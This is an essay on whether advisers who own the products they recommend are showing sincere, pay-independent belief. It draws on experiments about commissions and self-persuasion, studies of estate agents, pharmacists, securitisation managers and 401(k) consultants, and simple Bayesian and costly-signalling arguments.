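In *Bribing the Self*, advisers could still earn the commission when they made their recommendations. *Persistent bias in advice-giving* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) examines what happens after the commission ends.

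The advisers chose among three risky options. Option A was the riskiest, and the researchers designed it so that only people who enjoy risk should want it. Option C was the least risky, and B was in between. Advisers knew the possible payoffs and the odds, but their clients did not. The researchers offered one group of advisers a small bonus for recommending A to a first client, and a control group nothing. Then all the advisers chose an option for themselves and recommended one to a second client, with no bonus for either decision.

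| Share choosing option A | Offered the bonus at first | Never offered a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to the first client | More than half | Almost none |
| Adviser's own choice | Almost three times the control group's share | Just under 10% |
| Recommendation to the second client | 30% | Almost none |

These figures come from *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche's summary of their paper for an Oxford law blog. In the paper's abstract, they say that advisers with the earlier bonus chose A for themselves and recommended it again up to six times more often than the control group.

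These results are more informative than an adviser's brokerage account because the control group shows what advisers would choose without the bonus. Of every hundred advisers offered the bonus, more than fifty recommend A to the first client, and hardly any would have done so without it. A little over twenty-five choose A for themselves. Fewer than ten would have done so anyway, so the bonus accounts for roughly seventeen. The bonus also accounts for nearly all of the thirty who recommend A to the second client.

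The bonus swayed about half of the advisers at first, and part of that effect disappeared when the bonus ended. Some advisers probably knew that A was a poor choice for the client, since they stopped recommending it once they were no longer paid to. A minority kept choosing it when they had nothing to gain. The same offer in the same task seems to have led some advisers to knowingly give poor advice and changed what others chose for themselves.

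It also shows how misleading matching conduct can be. Suppose we met only the twenty-five or so advisers who chose A for themselves after being offered the bonus. They would look sincere, because they took the gamble with their own earnings and without being paid to. Yet roughly two thirds of them would have chosen something else if nobody had ever offered them money to recommend A. (This assumes that the bonus put nobody off A.)

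### Staying consistent to seem incorruptible

Chen and Gesche attribute the lasting effect to people's wish to see themselves as incorruptible. If an adviser prefers B but recommends A for the bonus, choosing B for himself would force him to admit that he made the recommendation for the money. By choosing A, he can tell himself that he recommended it because it was good.

We can write a simplified version of this argument as an inequality. Let $v_B$ and $v_A$ be what the two options are worth to him, with $v_B$ larger, and let $s$ be how much it would hurt him to feel that he had sold his opinion. He chooses A for himself if

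$$v_B - v_A < s.$$

An adviser who never got the offer has nothing to be ashamed of, so his $s$ is zero and he chooses B. An adviser who took the bonus and doesn't mind also chooses B. Advisers stick with A if they care about their integrity and can protect their opinion of it without giving up much. An adviser with some conscience is therefore more likely to repeat the bad advice than one with none.

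An adviser who chooses A might still think B is better, but accept a slightly worse option to avoid an uncomfortable thought. This resembles window dressing, except that he is trying to impress himself rather than a client. Or he might persuade himself that A really is better and so become a pay-influenced believer. Chen and Gesche favour the second account, in which people adjust their view of the options and then act on it with a clear conscience. But an observer who sees only the choice can't tell which explanation is right. The adviser's portfolio may reflect how he wants to see himself rather than what he would conclude about the funds if he looked at them afresh.

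Other explanations also fit the basic comparison. An adviser who has just recommended A may choose it for himself out of habit, because the bonus made him think harder about A's attractions, or because he wants to look consistent to the researchers rather than to himself. These possibilities matter for explaining why the effect lasts, but they matter less for deciding whether an adviser's own choice is independent of his pay, because under each of them the bonus still changed that choice.

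The timing result in *Bribing the Self* suggests that consistency can also improve advice. An adviser who has privately judged the investments before hearing about the commission has an honest opinion to stay consistent with. In the Chen and Gesche experiment, the bonus came first, so the advisers who accepted it had a paid recommendation to match. Beginners at a commission-based firm are usually closer to the second case, because they learn about the commissions at about the same time as the products.

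Chen and Gesche conclude that banning commissions may take a long time to improve advice, because advisers who have earned them for years may go on defending what they used to sell. Their results also give some reason for optimism, since the share of advisers recommending A fell from more than half to 30% as soon as the bonus ended. But these advisers had recommended an option only once, for a small bonus, and had little to defend, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an adviser would change after twenty years of selling active funds to his neighbours.

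### People who choose to see their incentive first

If hearing about the commission first makes it easier for advisers to believe in the product that earns it, some might want to hear about it first. Others might prefer to judge the products before they know about the commission, to protect themselves from that influence. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested this in experiments with 9,323 people acting as advisers.

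Each adviser recommended product A or product B. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2 and otherwise paid nothing, so it was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. The adviser didn't know which version he had, but he saw one random draw from it. He also earned 15 cents if he recommended the product the researchers had picked.

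Before the draw, the two products are worth the same on average. Afterwards they aren't. If the draw shows $2, the probability that B is the good version is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

| Draw from product B | Probability that B is the good version | Average value of B | Average value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2/3 | $1.33 | $1.20 |
| $0 | 1/4 | $1.00 | $1.20 |

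Suppose the draw shows $0 and the adviser earns his 15 cents by recommending B. His recommendation costs the client 20 cents on average. But if he gives the draw little weight, and thinks the probability that B is good has fallen only from 50% to 40%, B still seems worth $1.12 and the harm seems to be only 8 cents. If he ignores the draw completely, he sees no harm and can take the money without feeling he has done wrong. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call this ability to play down unwelcome information "cognitive flexibility".

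In a first experiment, the researchers set the order at random. Advisers who saw the draw first were more likely to recommend the better product when the commission conflicted with the client's interest. The order made no difference when there was no conflict. This supports the timing result in *Bribing the Self* with new participants and different products, but two researchers worked on both studies, so a replication by others would be stronger evidence.

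Next, the researchers let advisers choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45% of a general online sample chose to see the draw first, as did 55% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When it cost money, 30% of advisers still paid to see the draw first, which limits bias, and 41% paid to see the commission first, which makes bias easier.

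Some advisers who asked to see their commission first may just have been curious about their pay. But advisers who preferred to see the draw first also behaved better in a separate task and were more willing to go without any information about the commission. And when the researchers reduced what advisers could gain from biased beliefs, only 13% asked to see the commission first. Both results suggest that at least some advisers understood how the order would affect them, although a smaller reward also gives people less reason to be curious.

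The researchers then gave each adviser a 75% chance of getting his preferred order and a 25% chance of getting the opposite one. This let them separate the effect of what an adviser saw first from the effect of the kind of person he was. Among advisers who faced a conflict of interest and got the order they wanted, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked to see the draw first. There was no gap among those who got the opposite order.

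Character alone therefore doesn't explain who gave self-serving advice. Among people who wanted to see the commission first, those who had to look at the draw first gave better advice than those who saw the commission first. People who tried to protect themselves from bias but couldn't gave worse advice than those who could.

The advisers' stated beliefs followed their recommendations. When the draw went against their financial interest, their beliefs stayed closer to the original 50% than when it favoured them. But inattention probably explains some of this. Advisers who asked to see the commission first, and were shown it first, also reacted less to draws that favoured them, as people would if they paid less attention to whatever came second. There was only weak evidence that seeing the commission first made their reactions more one-sided.

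In this experiment, people who sought out the biasing order could still take advantage of it, although some philosophers have argued that nobody can deceive himself on purpose because he would know what he was doing. Such a person is somewhere between a knowing seller and a pay-influenced believer. He may believe his advice when he gives it, but he has some responsibility for the belief because he arranged to form it under favourable conditions.

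*Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia 2020), an earlier version of the study, suggests that firms could tell advisers the commission on a new product only after they have studied it. This might help with an unfamiliar insurance policy, but it would do little for the choice between active and index funds, since every experienced adviser knows which kind pays more. Firms would also need a reason to do it. When third parties decided whether advisers saw the product or the commission first, those whose own pay depended on the client's result chose the product first more often, but a dealer that depends on commissions has the opposite incentive.

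### Why Canadian advisers hardly changed

In these experiments, a small payment changed people's beliefs or their own choices within a single task. But Canadian advisers bought much the same kinds of funds before, during and after careers in which they earned their living from commissions.

The purchases of former advisers can be reconciled with the experiments, because Chen and Gesche also found that some people stuck with their choice after the payments stopped. Suppose a man has told clients for fifteen years that active funds are worth their fees. If he buys index funds in the month he retires, he comes close to admitting that he was wrong or that commissions swayed him, which would threaten his opinion of himself even though he no longer has clients.

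The main difficulty for the idea that commissions change what people want for themselves comes from the beginners in the Canadian data. If the idea is right, they should have bought noticeably different funds after they started the job.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect because so little is at stake. People who stand to lose a small sum have little reason to guard against flattering themselves, and they have no settled opinion about an option they first saw a few minutes ago. An adviser investing his retirement savings has more reason to be careful. But a career selling active funds affects both sides of the inequality above. It gives an adviser more to lose by making a mistake, but also more to lose by admitting one, and it gives him years to collect reasons for his view. It is also unclear whether people with more to gain deceive themselves more. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia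 found that demand for seeing the commission first fell when they reduced the gains from biased beliefs, but did not rise similarly when they increased those gains.

The Canadian data also left less room for change than the experiment did. Fewer than one in ten people in the experiment's control group chose the riskiest option for themselves, so a bonus could easily raise that share. In Canada, nearly all the future advisers who invested in funds already held active ones before anyone paid them to recommend one, so commissions could hardly have increased their preference for active funds. Commissions could still have made them chase returns more or buy more expensive funds, but neither measure changed reliably.

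Those measures could still have missed the kind of change the experiments found. In the laboratory, a payment moved people from one specific product to another. The Canadian comparison used cost and past returns to rank the funds that advisers bought. If a new adviser came to prefer one company's fund to another's because it paid him more, the ranks of his funds would not change as long as both cost about the same and had done equally well.

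Selection into the trade is another likely reason the experimental results differ from the Canadian records. Experimenters offer the commission to ordinary people at random, including sceptics who would never have applied for a job selling active funds. The advisers in the Canadian records wanted the job and most already liked the product, so both results can be right. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia add that experts may choose firms whose handling of conflicts suits them, so those who want to see the incentive first could end up at firms that let them.

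Even without the influence of pay, the way people normally give advice may account for much of the resemblance between advisers and clients. Haliassos, Kosyakova and Otter (2024) asked professional advisers and laymen how much various investors should put into risky assets. The investors were hypothetical and briefly described, so there was nobody to sell to. Both groups took the investors' circumstances into account, broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. Since laymen don't live on commissions, commissions aren't needed to explain why people advise others in line with their own investments. The study shows how an adviser's preferences reach his clients, but not where those preferences come from.

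An adviser may have believed in costly advice before he earned his first commission. The future advisers in the Canadian data were already clients of commission-paid advisers, and pay could have shaped those advisers' beliefs in the way it did in these experiments. If a future adviser picked up the beliefs as a client, his adviser's pay influenced his opinion indirectly.

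## Other professionals whose own choices were compared with their work

The Canadian advisers mostly bought for themselves what they sold to clients. Economists have made similar comparisons in other occupations, and the results vary. Estate agents sell their own homes differently from their clients' homes, and pharmacists avoid brands that other shoppers pay extra for. If all professionals made the same choices for themselves as for clients, out of habit or because they handle the same products every day, we could learn little about the advisers from their purchases.

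### Estate agents who sell their own homes

An estate agent has less reason than the seller to hold out for a higher price, because he earns only a small share of it and every extra week of viewings takes up his time.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that real estate agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. After adjusting for recorded differences between the properties, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas reported a similar pattern in 2005, according to Han and Hong (2020).

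On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. If the agent keeps 1.5% of the price (an assumed figure), he earns about $170 more when a client holds out for the higher price, but nearly all of the $11,100 when he holds out on his own house. He therefore has a reason to recommend the first decent offer to a client and to turn down the same offer himself.

Comparing how real estate agents sell their own homes with how they sell clients' homes is a good test because the agent does the same job in both cases, and the main difference is who gets the money. If he sincerely thought quick sales were best, he would sell his own home quickly too. Still, agents' homes may be better in ways the records don't show, and a client who has already bought his next house may have a good reason to accept less. Some agents may also put less effort into a client's sale without deciding to shortchange him.

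### What pharmacists and chefs buy

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, by Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, compares pharmacists' purchases with those of ordinary shoppers for products whose national brand and shop's own brand are physically the same. When buying headache remedies, pharmacists chose the national brand 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

A shop's own brand can cost a third as much as the name brand, according to *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums*, a summary from NBER, an American economic research organisation. If the name brand cost $6 and the shop's own brand $2, the average consumer would spend $3.04 per purchase and the average pharmacist $2.36.

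Chefs behaved similarly when they bought staples such as salt and sugar. The share of national brands in their purchases was 12 percentage points lower than for similar people who weren't chefs. In a wider analysis of 50 types of health product and 241 types of food and drink, Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that shoppers' mistakes explain a sizable share of the extra price of branded health products, but much less of it for most food and drink. A chef who pays more for a brand of coffee may just like the taste, so his choice is weaker evidence of what he knows about prices and quality.

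These figures cover what pharmacists bought, not what they recommended, so they don't show whether pharmacists are honest with customers. The figures do show that experts can act on what they know when they spend their own money. The Canadian advisers also considered themselves experts, yet they paid slightly more for their funds than their clients did.

One likely reason for the difference is that a pharmacist can read on the packet that both tablets contain the same drug, whereas an adviser who believes in skilled managers doesn't see an index fund as the same product at a lower price.

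### Mortgage managers who bought homes before the crash

The closest parallel to the Canadian advisers comes from the American housing boom. Banks bundled home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, a practice called securitisation. House prices in twenty large cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many of these investments collapsed. The official inquiry into the crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and many people suspected that the sellers had known a crash was coming.

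*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that mid-level managers in the securitisation industry bought and sold for themselves. The researchers took 400 managers from the list of 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced them through public property records. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who traded or valued securitised assets. The researchers compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, while the lawyers were about the same age as the managers and lived in the same areas.

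Someone who expects a housing crash may still keep his home, because moving is expensive and nobody knows exactly when prices will fall. It is much easier to avoid buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. So a manager who kept his family home in 2005 may have been worried about the market, but one who also bought a holiday home probably wasn't.

| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
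|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home, in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return from 2000 to 2010, minus the return from never trading, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The managers added to their property during the boom rather than selling early. The difference in purchases was largest in 2005, when they bought more than both the analysts and the lawyers, though only the difference from the analysts was too big to be due to chance. If the managers had known more than outsiders, as suspected, they should have bought less than both groups.

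House prices rose faster in Los Angeles than in New York and later fell further, so managers in Southern California should have been especially careful if they had recognised the bubble. Instead, they bought more housing than local analysts did, and by a wider margin than in New York, although the Californian comparison covers only 52 people.

The last row of the table compares what people earned in a simplified portfolio of homes and cash with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. After allowing for age, trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Among the managers, those who worked for firms that issued the securities, and so had the most obvious opportunity to deceive investors, did 6 points worse than those who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide,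 also did worse than those at the firms that fared best.

### Other reasons for buying in a boom

Large bonuses are one alternative explanation, since a manager who receives one may buy a beach house even if he expects its price to fall. The average income that managers reported when buying a home rose from about $246,000 before the boom to about $339,000 during it. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected his bonuses to stop, and so should have bought a home that was modest for his income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this. The average price of managers' homes rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, although the median fell slightly. Managers were also quicker than either comparison group to sell these homes during the crash, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

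The managers don't seem to have bought homes with borrowed money planning to leave the lender with the loss. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, much as the analysts did, and they didn't favour states where lenders have trouble recovering such losses.

Property records don't show people's other investments, so some managers could have bought homes while betting against housing in the stock market. The researchers think such bets were unlikely to have protected them fully, because betting against house prices was difficult and expensive. It would also have been an odd strategy for someone who could have avoided the risk by not buying a second home.

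### How far the purchases clear the managers

The managers' home purchases are good evidence that most of them did not expect house prices to fall across the country, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the loans they sold. In emails disclosed in later lawsuits, bankers called some mortgage securities garbage. A manager could have agreed and still bought a second home if he expected many of the borrowers to default but houses in his own neighbourhood to keep their value. Cheng and colleagues caution that the managers were unlikely to have had subprime mortgages, the loans to people with poor credit, so their homes don't show what they believed about that part of the market.

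The results are also averages, so a few managers could have seen the crash coming, sold their homes and kept quiet without changing the figures much.

The managers who sincerely trusted the housing market were still wrong, and an investor who bought securities because the seller owned two homes himself would still have lost money when house prices fell. The shared optimism may even have made the damage worse. A bank that resells its loans has little reason to check whether borrowers can pay, and even less if its staff believe that house prices never fall, because the house would then always cover the debt.

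Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed pay could have distorted the managers' beliefs, and that their tests can't distinguish this from other causes of the managers' optimism. The purchases are therefore evidence that the managers believed in what they sold, but they don't show whether pay influenced that belief.

The managers may not have been careless either, since Cheng and colleagues allow that even someone who weighed all the available information properly might have missed the bubble. A preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reports that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. This is weak evidence that others close to the market judged it better, because the lawyers could also have done well without foreseeing a crash.

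### Retirement plans for consultants and fund-company staff

Many American employers offer a retirement plan called a 401(k), in which the employer chooses a menu of funds and each employee invests in some of them. Consultants often help to choose the menu. Dvorak (2014), in *Do 401k plan advisors take their own advice?*, found that the funds missing from consultants' own plans were the more expensive ones. He also found that clients of the same consultant tended to have the same funds, and to add and drop the same ones, which suggests that the consultant influenced the choice of funds.

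Dvorak considers the difference in cost consistent with a conflict of interest, because consultants often earn more when their clients' funds cost more. The plans otherwise overlapped so much that a consultant could truthfully tell a client that he used most of the recommended funds himself, although the ones he didn't use were more expensive for the client.

Dvorak and Norbu (2013) studied the retirement plans of people who work for mutual fund companies. According to Linnainmaa and colleagues' summary, these employees invested disproportionately in their own firm's expensive, actively managed funds. *Mutual funds*, an article from Union College, where Dvorak teaches, adds that funds from other companies usually made up a small part of the average employee's portfolio and mostly filled gaps in what the employer sold.

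This is weaker evidence of belief than the managers' homes, even though the conduct seems to match. Employees can choose only from the menu, and their employer has a commercial reason to fill it with its own funds. A fund company's salesmen would find it hard to explain why its staff's savings were in a rival's funds, so the company may choose the menu for appearances. Employees may also invest in the firm's products out of loyalty. Cheng and colleagues chose to study homes partly because loyalty can affect whether people buy their employer's shares.

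According to Union College, companies whose own funds had higher expense ratios were the most likely to offer outside funds to their staff. Some of them may have recognised that their funds were too expensive for their own staff while continuing to sell them to the public. But a small company may charge more and also have fewer types of fund, so it would need outside funds anyway.

### When honest advisers do something different themselves

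Advisers who don't follow their own advice may still give it honestly. *Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015) reviews research on well-meaning advisers who recommend one thing and do another. In one survey, female gynaecologists advised patients to have breast screening earlier and more often than they had it themselves.

Some of these doctors may have earned money from referrals or feared a lawsuit if they missed a cancer. But a doctor may also believe in frequent screening yet keep putting off her own appointment. Her advice would then reflect her beliefs better than her conduct does. She may also exaggerate the urgency because she knows patients delay, or she may worry more about a patient's health than her own.

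Dana and Cain cite an analysis of 18 studies in which people avoided risk more when choosing for someone else than for themselves. The difference appeared almost entirely when the other person could lose something, and was much smaller when only the size of a gain was uncertain. Dana and Cain suggest that we feel other people's losses more strongly than their gains. An adviser also expects more blame for a loss than credit for a gain, so he can protect himself by recommending something safe.

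The pattern reverses for some social risks. People are more willing to tell a friend to ask someone out than to do it themselves, perhaps because others admire that kind of courage.

An adviser who keeps most of his savings in shares and puts a client mostly in bonds may therefore sincerely believe in both choices. But caution doesn't explain the consultants' plans well, because a higher expense ratio doesn't make a fund safer.

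The estate agents are a harder case. Accepting a firm offer is the cautious choice, since a better one may never come. An agent who fears blame may recommend it to a client and still take the gamble with his own house. His commission would lead him to do the same, so both could contribute to the 3.7%. Agents on a fixed salary would be a useful comparison, because they would have the same fear of blame but wouldn't earn more from a quick sale.

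Dana and Cain recommend asking an adviser "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?", because the first question makes him worry less about being blamed. They also suggest that advisers who want to help should generally recommend what they would choose for themselves, unless they have strong evidence that their tastes are unusual. This can reduce needless caution, but the answer still depends on the adviser's own judgement, and many of the Canadian advisers could have answered honestly and named an expensive fund.

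## What matching conduct can and cannot prove

A client who hears that his adviser owns the same fund may conclude that the adviser has judged it honestly. "Honestly" can mean that the adviser believes what he says, that his belief doesn't depend on his pay, or that it is true.

A seller who recommends a fund he thinks is bad can still give good advice by accident, if the fund goes on to beat the market.

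Owning the fund he recommends is mainly evidence that an adviser believes his own advice. That evidence is weaker if many advisers would own the fund without believing in it.

### How much a match should change our minds

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*. This is how often we would see the evidence if one explanation were true, divided by how often we would see it if a rival explanation were true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

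*Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, uses a well-known medical example. One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, so a positive result is about 8 times as likely in women with cancer. But a woman who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive. People usually guess too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.

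The same arithmetic works for advisers, shown here with invented numbers. In a group of 1,000 advisers, half are knowing sellers, 30% are pay-influenced believers and 20% are independent believers. In this group, 20% of the knowing sellers own what they recommend, perhaps for show, and 90% of each kind of believer do.

| | All advisers | Those who own what they recommend | Share of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
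| Knowing sellers | 500 | 100 | 18% |
| Pay-influenced believers | 300 | 270 | 49% |
| Independent believers | 200 | 180 | 33% |

Believers are 4.5 times as likely as knowing sellers to own what they recommend, so an adviser whose holdings match the advice is much less likely to be a knowing seller. But pay-influenced and independent believers match equally often, so the pay-influenced ones still outnumber the independent ones by three to two. A match raises the chance that the adviser is an independent believer from 20% to 33%, but only because it excludes most knowing sellers.

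On these numbers, a mismatch would be stronger evidence than a match. Of the 450 advisers who don't own what they recommend, 400, or 89%, are knowing sellers. This inference may be unfair to honest advisers with good reasons to invest differently, such as a young adviser with elderly clients. If there are many of them, the 90% is too high.

Several matches may add little to the first. An adviser who bought one fund to impress clients probably bought his others for the same reason. If he owns five of the funds he sells, multiplying together a factor of 4.5 for each would favour sincerity by more than 1,800 to 1, which probably overstates the evidence.

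If some people buy what they sell in order to feel incorruptible, as Chen and Gesche's experiment suggests, advisers whose beliefs were influenced by pay might follow their own advice more often than advisers who formed their beliefs independently. If the rates were 95% and 80%, for example, following their own advice would be slight evidence that pay had influenced an adviser's beliefs.

### People who bet on beliefs that suit them

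A belief shaped by pay may survive even when the believer has to risk his own money on it. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment that tested something close to this. People took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident, even though a wrong bet would cost them money. In the same experiment, confidence made people more persuasive, so a salesman may profit from believing his own pitch.

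Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same thing at international debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned a side to argue. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and grew more confident in its position. Because the assignment was random, their earlier opinions can't explain the pattern. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments.

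An earlier draft, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that debaters also became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side. An observer who saw only the donation would take it as a sign of conviction. He might be right, but the conviction would have come from the side the debater was assigned. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention donations, so this result deserves less weight than the others. The debaters also wanted to win rather than earn a commission. Still, these studies support the assumption that people whose beliefs are influenced by their pay will often back those beliefs with money.

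### Evidence that separates the two kinds of believer

To tell an adviser who formed his belief independently from one whose pay influenced it, we need evidence that is more common in one group than in the other. An obvious candidate is evidence that the adviser held the belief before the pay began.

Suppose we learn that an adviser was buying active funds before he thought of selling them. Assume this is true of 80% of independent believers, but only 30% of pay-influenced believers and 30% of knowing sellers. Assume also that, within each group, early buyers are as likely as the others to own what they recommend today. Among the 550 advisers with matching conduct, the early buyers would then be 144 independent believers, 81 pay-influenced believers and 30 knowing sellers. The shares become 56%, 32% and 12%, so the adviser is now more likely than not to be an independent believer.

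The figure for pay-influenced believers is 30% rather than zero because pay can preserve a belief as well as create one. An adviser who believed in active funds at 25 might have changed his mind at 40, after reading the performance figures, if his income hadn't depended on those funds.

Early purchases are much weaker evidence in a country where almost every investor makes them. If 95% of independent believers and 90% of everyone else had bought active funds early, the share of independent believers would rise only from 33% overall to 34% among early buyers. This limits what we can learn from the Canadian advisers who held active funds before they began their careers.

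A less common early habit, such as an unusually strong preference for the previous year's best-performing funds, would be more informative. So would advice that earns the adviser less. If he thinks highly of a fund that pays him nothing and recommends it over one that pays him well, his commission can't easily explain his opinion.

### Independent and still wrong

Even if we knew that an adviser's belief was independent, it could still be false. The Canadian advisers were sincere, but their own portfolios trailed a passive portfolio with the same risk by about 3% a year.

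An adviser's sincere belief in a fund is evidence that the fund is good only if he is more likely to believe in good funds than in bad ones. According to Morningstar, one in four American active funds survived and beat the average index fund in its category over ten years. If an adviser would believe in 90% of these winners and 80% of the other funds, a fund he believes in has a 27% chance of being a winner, compared with 25% for a fund picked at random. If an equally sincere adviser would believe in 90% of the winners but only 30% of the rest, the chance rises to 50%, which makes his opinion much more informative.

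### What makes conduct strong evidence

Economists and biologists have studied a related problem under the name *costly signalling*. A signal is reliable when sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality in question but not for people who lack it. Finishing a difficult degree while working full time is good evidence of diligence, because a lazy student would find it much harder. The signal doesn't have to be a burden to someone who sends it honestly. A gang tattoo may be no trouble to a loyal member, but it can get a deserter killed.

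By this logic, matching conduct is stronger evidence of belief the more it would cost an adviser who didn't believe in the fund. The cost is low on a small account, such as the median Canadian adviser's. But an adviser who keeps C$500,000 in a fund that he expects to trail an index fund by 2% a year would give up C$10,000 a year, before any commission he gets back. A promise to hold the fund for ten years would be stronger evidence than the purchase alone, because a believer would mind it less than a sceptic.

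Matching conduct is evidence of belief only if the adviser also had a real choice, unlike fund-company staff who can only pick from their employer's menu. An employee gives stronger evidence if he puts in extra savings that he could have invested elsewhere.

Conduct that others can't see is better evidence because the adviser has nobody to impress but himself. But outsiders usually learn about private conduct from the adviser, who may mention the one fund he shares with his clients and leave out the eight he doesn't. The Canadian study avoided this problem because the dealers, rather than the advisers, supplied the records. Linnainmaa and colleagues add that holding similar portfolios may build trust and encourage clients to take risks, even if the advisers did not buy the funds for that purpose. A visible purchase can therefore make clients more confident without improving the advice.

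Finally, we should ask whether the adviser would have made the same choice anyway. When most people make a choice out of habit or for lack of alternatives, we learn little from one more person making it. This is why we learned more from the securitisation managers' second homes than from the homes they already lived in.

All four conditions affect how many knowing sellers would match. The next table uses the same 1,000 invented advisers and keeps the matching rate for both kinds of believer at 90%.

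| Type of conduct | Knowing sellers who match | Knowing sellers among those who match | Independent believers among those who match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, private and hard to reverse | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Ordinary purchase | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| Cheap and visible to clients | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| What nearly everyone does | 90% | 50% | 20% |

Better conduct can nearly rule out the possibility that an adviser is selling advice he doesn't believe in. But even in the top row, pay-influenced believers outnumber independent ones by three to two, because they have no more reason than independent believers to avoid a larger or more private purchase.

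### Whether having money at stake improves judgement

An adviser could reply that owning the fund shows more than sincerity. His own savings are in it, so he has a strong reason to check whether it is any good, and a belief he has checked carefully is more likely to be true and less likely to depend on his commission. If so, matching conduct is evidence of honest judgement in all three senses.

People do try harder when more is at stake. Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, including the cancer question. Some could earn up to $1.30 for correct answers and others up to $130, more than a typical month's income for them. Students offered the larger reward spent about 40% longer on the problems, but in five of the six tasks there was no detectable difference in how often they were wrong. Even with the larger reward, error rates ranged from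 40% to 90%. A group of 68 economists and students of the field had predicted that performance would improve by an average of 25%.

The exception was a test of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone who adds up the prices will notice the mistake, so taking more care helps. Extra time is less useful on the cancer question for someone who doesn't know how to combine the percentages. Enke and colleagues similarly suggest that on harder problems people lack the right method rather than the effort.

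Larger rewards may not overcome a convenient belief either. When Schwardmann and colleagues increased the reward for accuracy tenfold at the debating competitions, debaters still favoured their own side.

These experiments are a limited test of the adviser's argument because the students had little time and worked on unfamiliar puzzles. An investor has years to learn from his mistakes, although whether he does depends on what experience can teach him.

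Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who spent much of his studying its successes, agree that experience produces skilled intuition only when the situation contains reliable clues and the person has enough opportunity to learn them. An experienced nurse can often tell that a baby is developing an infection, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick babies. Public information is unlikely to contain similar clues to a share's future price, because other investors would already have acted on them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among livestock judges and test pilots but poor performance among stockbrokers. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that one shouldn't trust stockbrokers' judgement when they pick individual shares.

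Returns on an adviser's own account are a particularly slow teacher. If his portfolio's yearly return, measured against a passive benchmark, varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, his average over *n* years has a standard error of σ/√*n*. To be reasonably sure that a shortfall of α a year isn't just bad luck, he needs it to be about twice the standard error, which takes

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

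years. The avoidable risk in the average Canadian adviser's portfolio was 8.1% a year. With a shortfall of 3%, he would need about 29 years. A benchmark that resembled his holdings more closely would remove some of the noise, but even with a σ of 5% he would need 11 years. He would also have to make the comparison in the first place. If he earns 5% in a year when the index earns 8%, his statement shows a gain.

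Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An adviser may have a milder version of this problem if disappointed clients leave quietly and satisfied ones stay to thank him.

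Even clear feedback may not change a person's mind. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate.

An adviser can look up what a fund charges and read scorecards covering thousands of funds, which would teach him far more than his own returns. But people tend to give more weight to information that suits them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that this kind of selective evaluation causes self-serving judgements of fairness in negotiations. An adviser who reads that most active funds trail their index can tell himself that he picks from the minority that don't. Owning the funds doesn't seem to have corrected such beliefs in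 Canada, where new advisers did not move toward cheaper funds as their careers went on.

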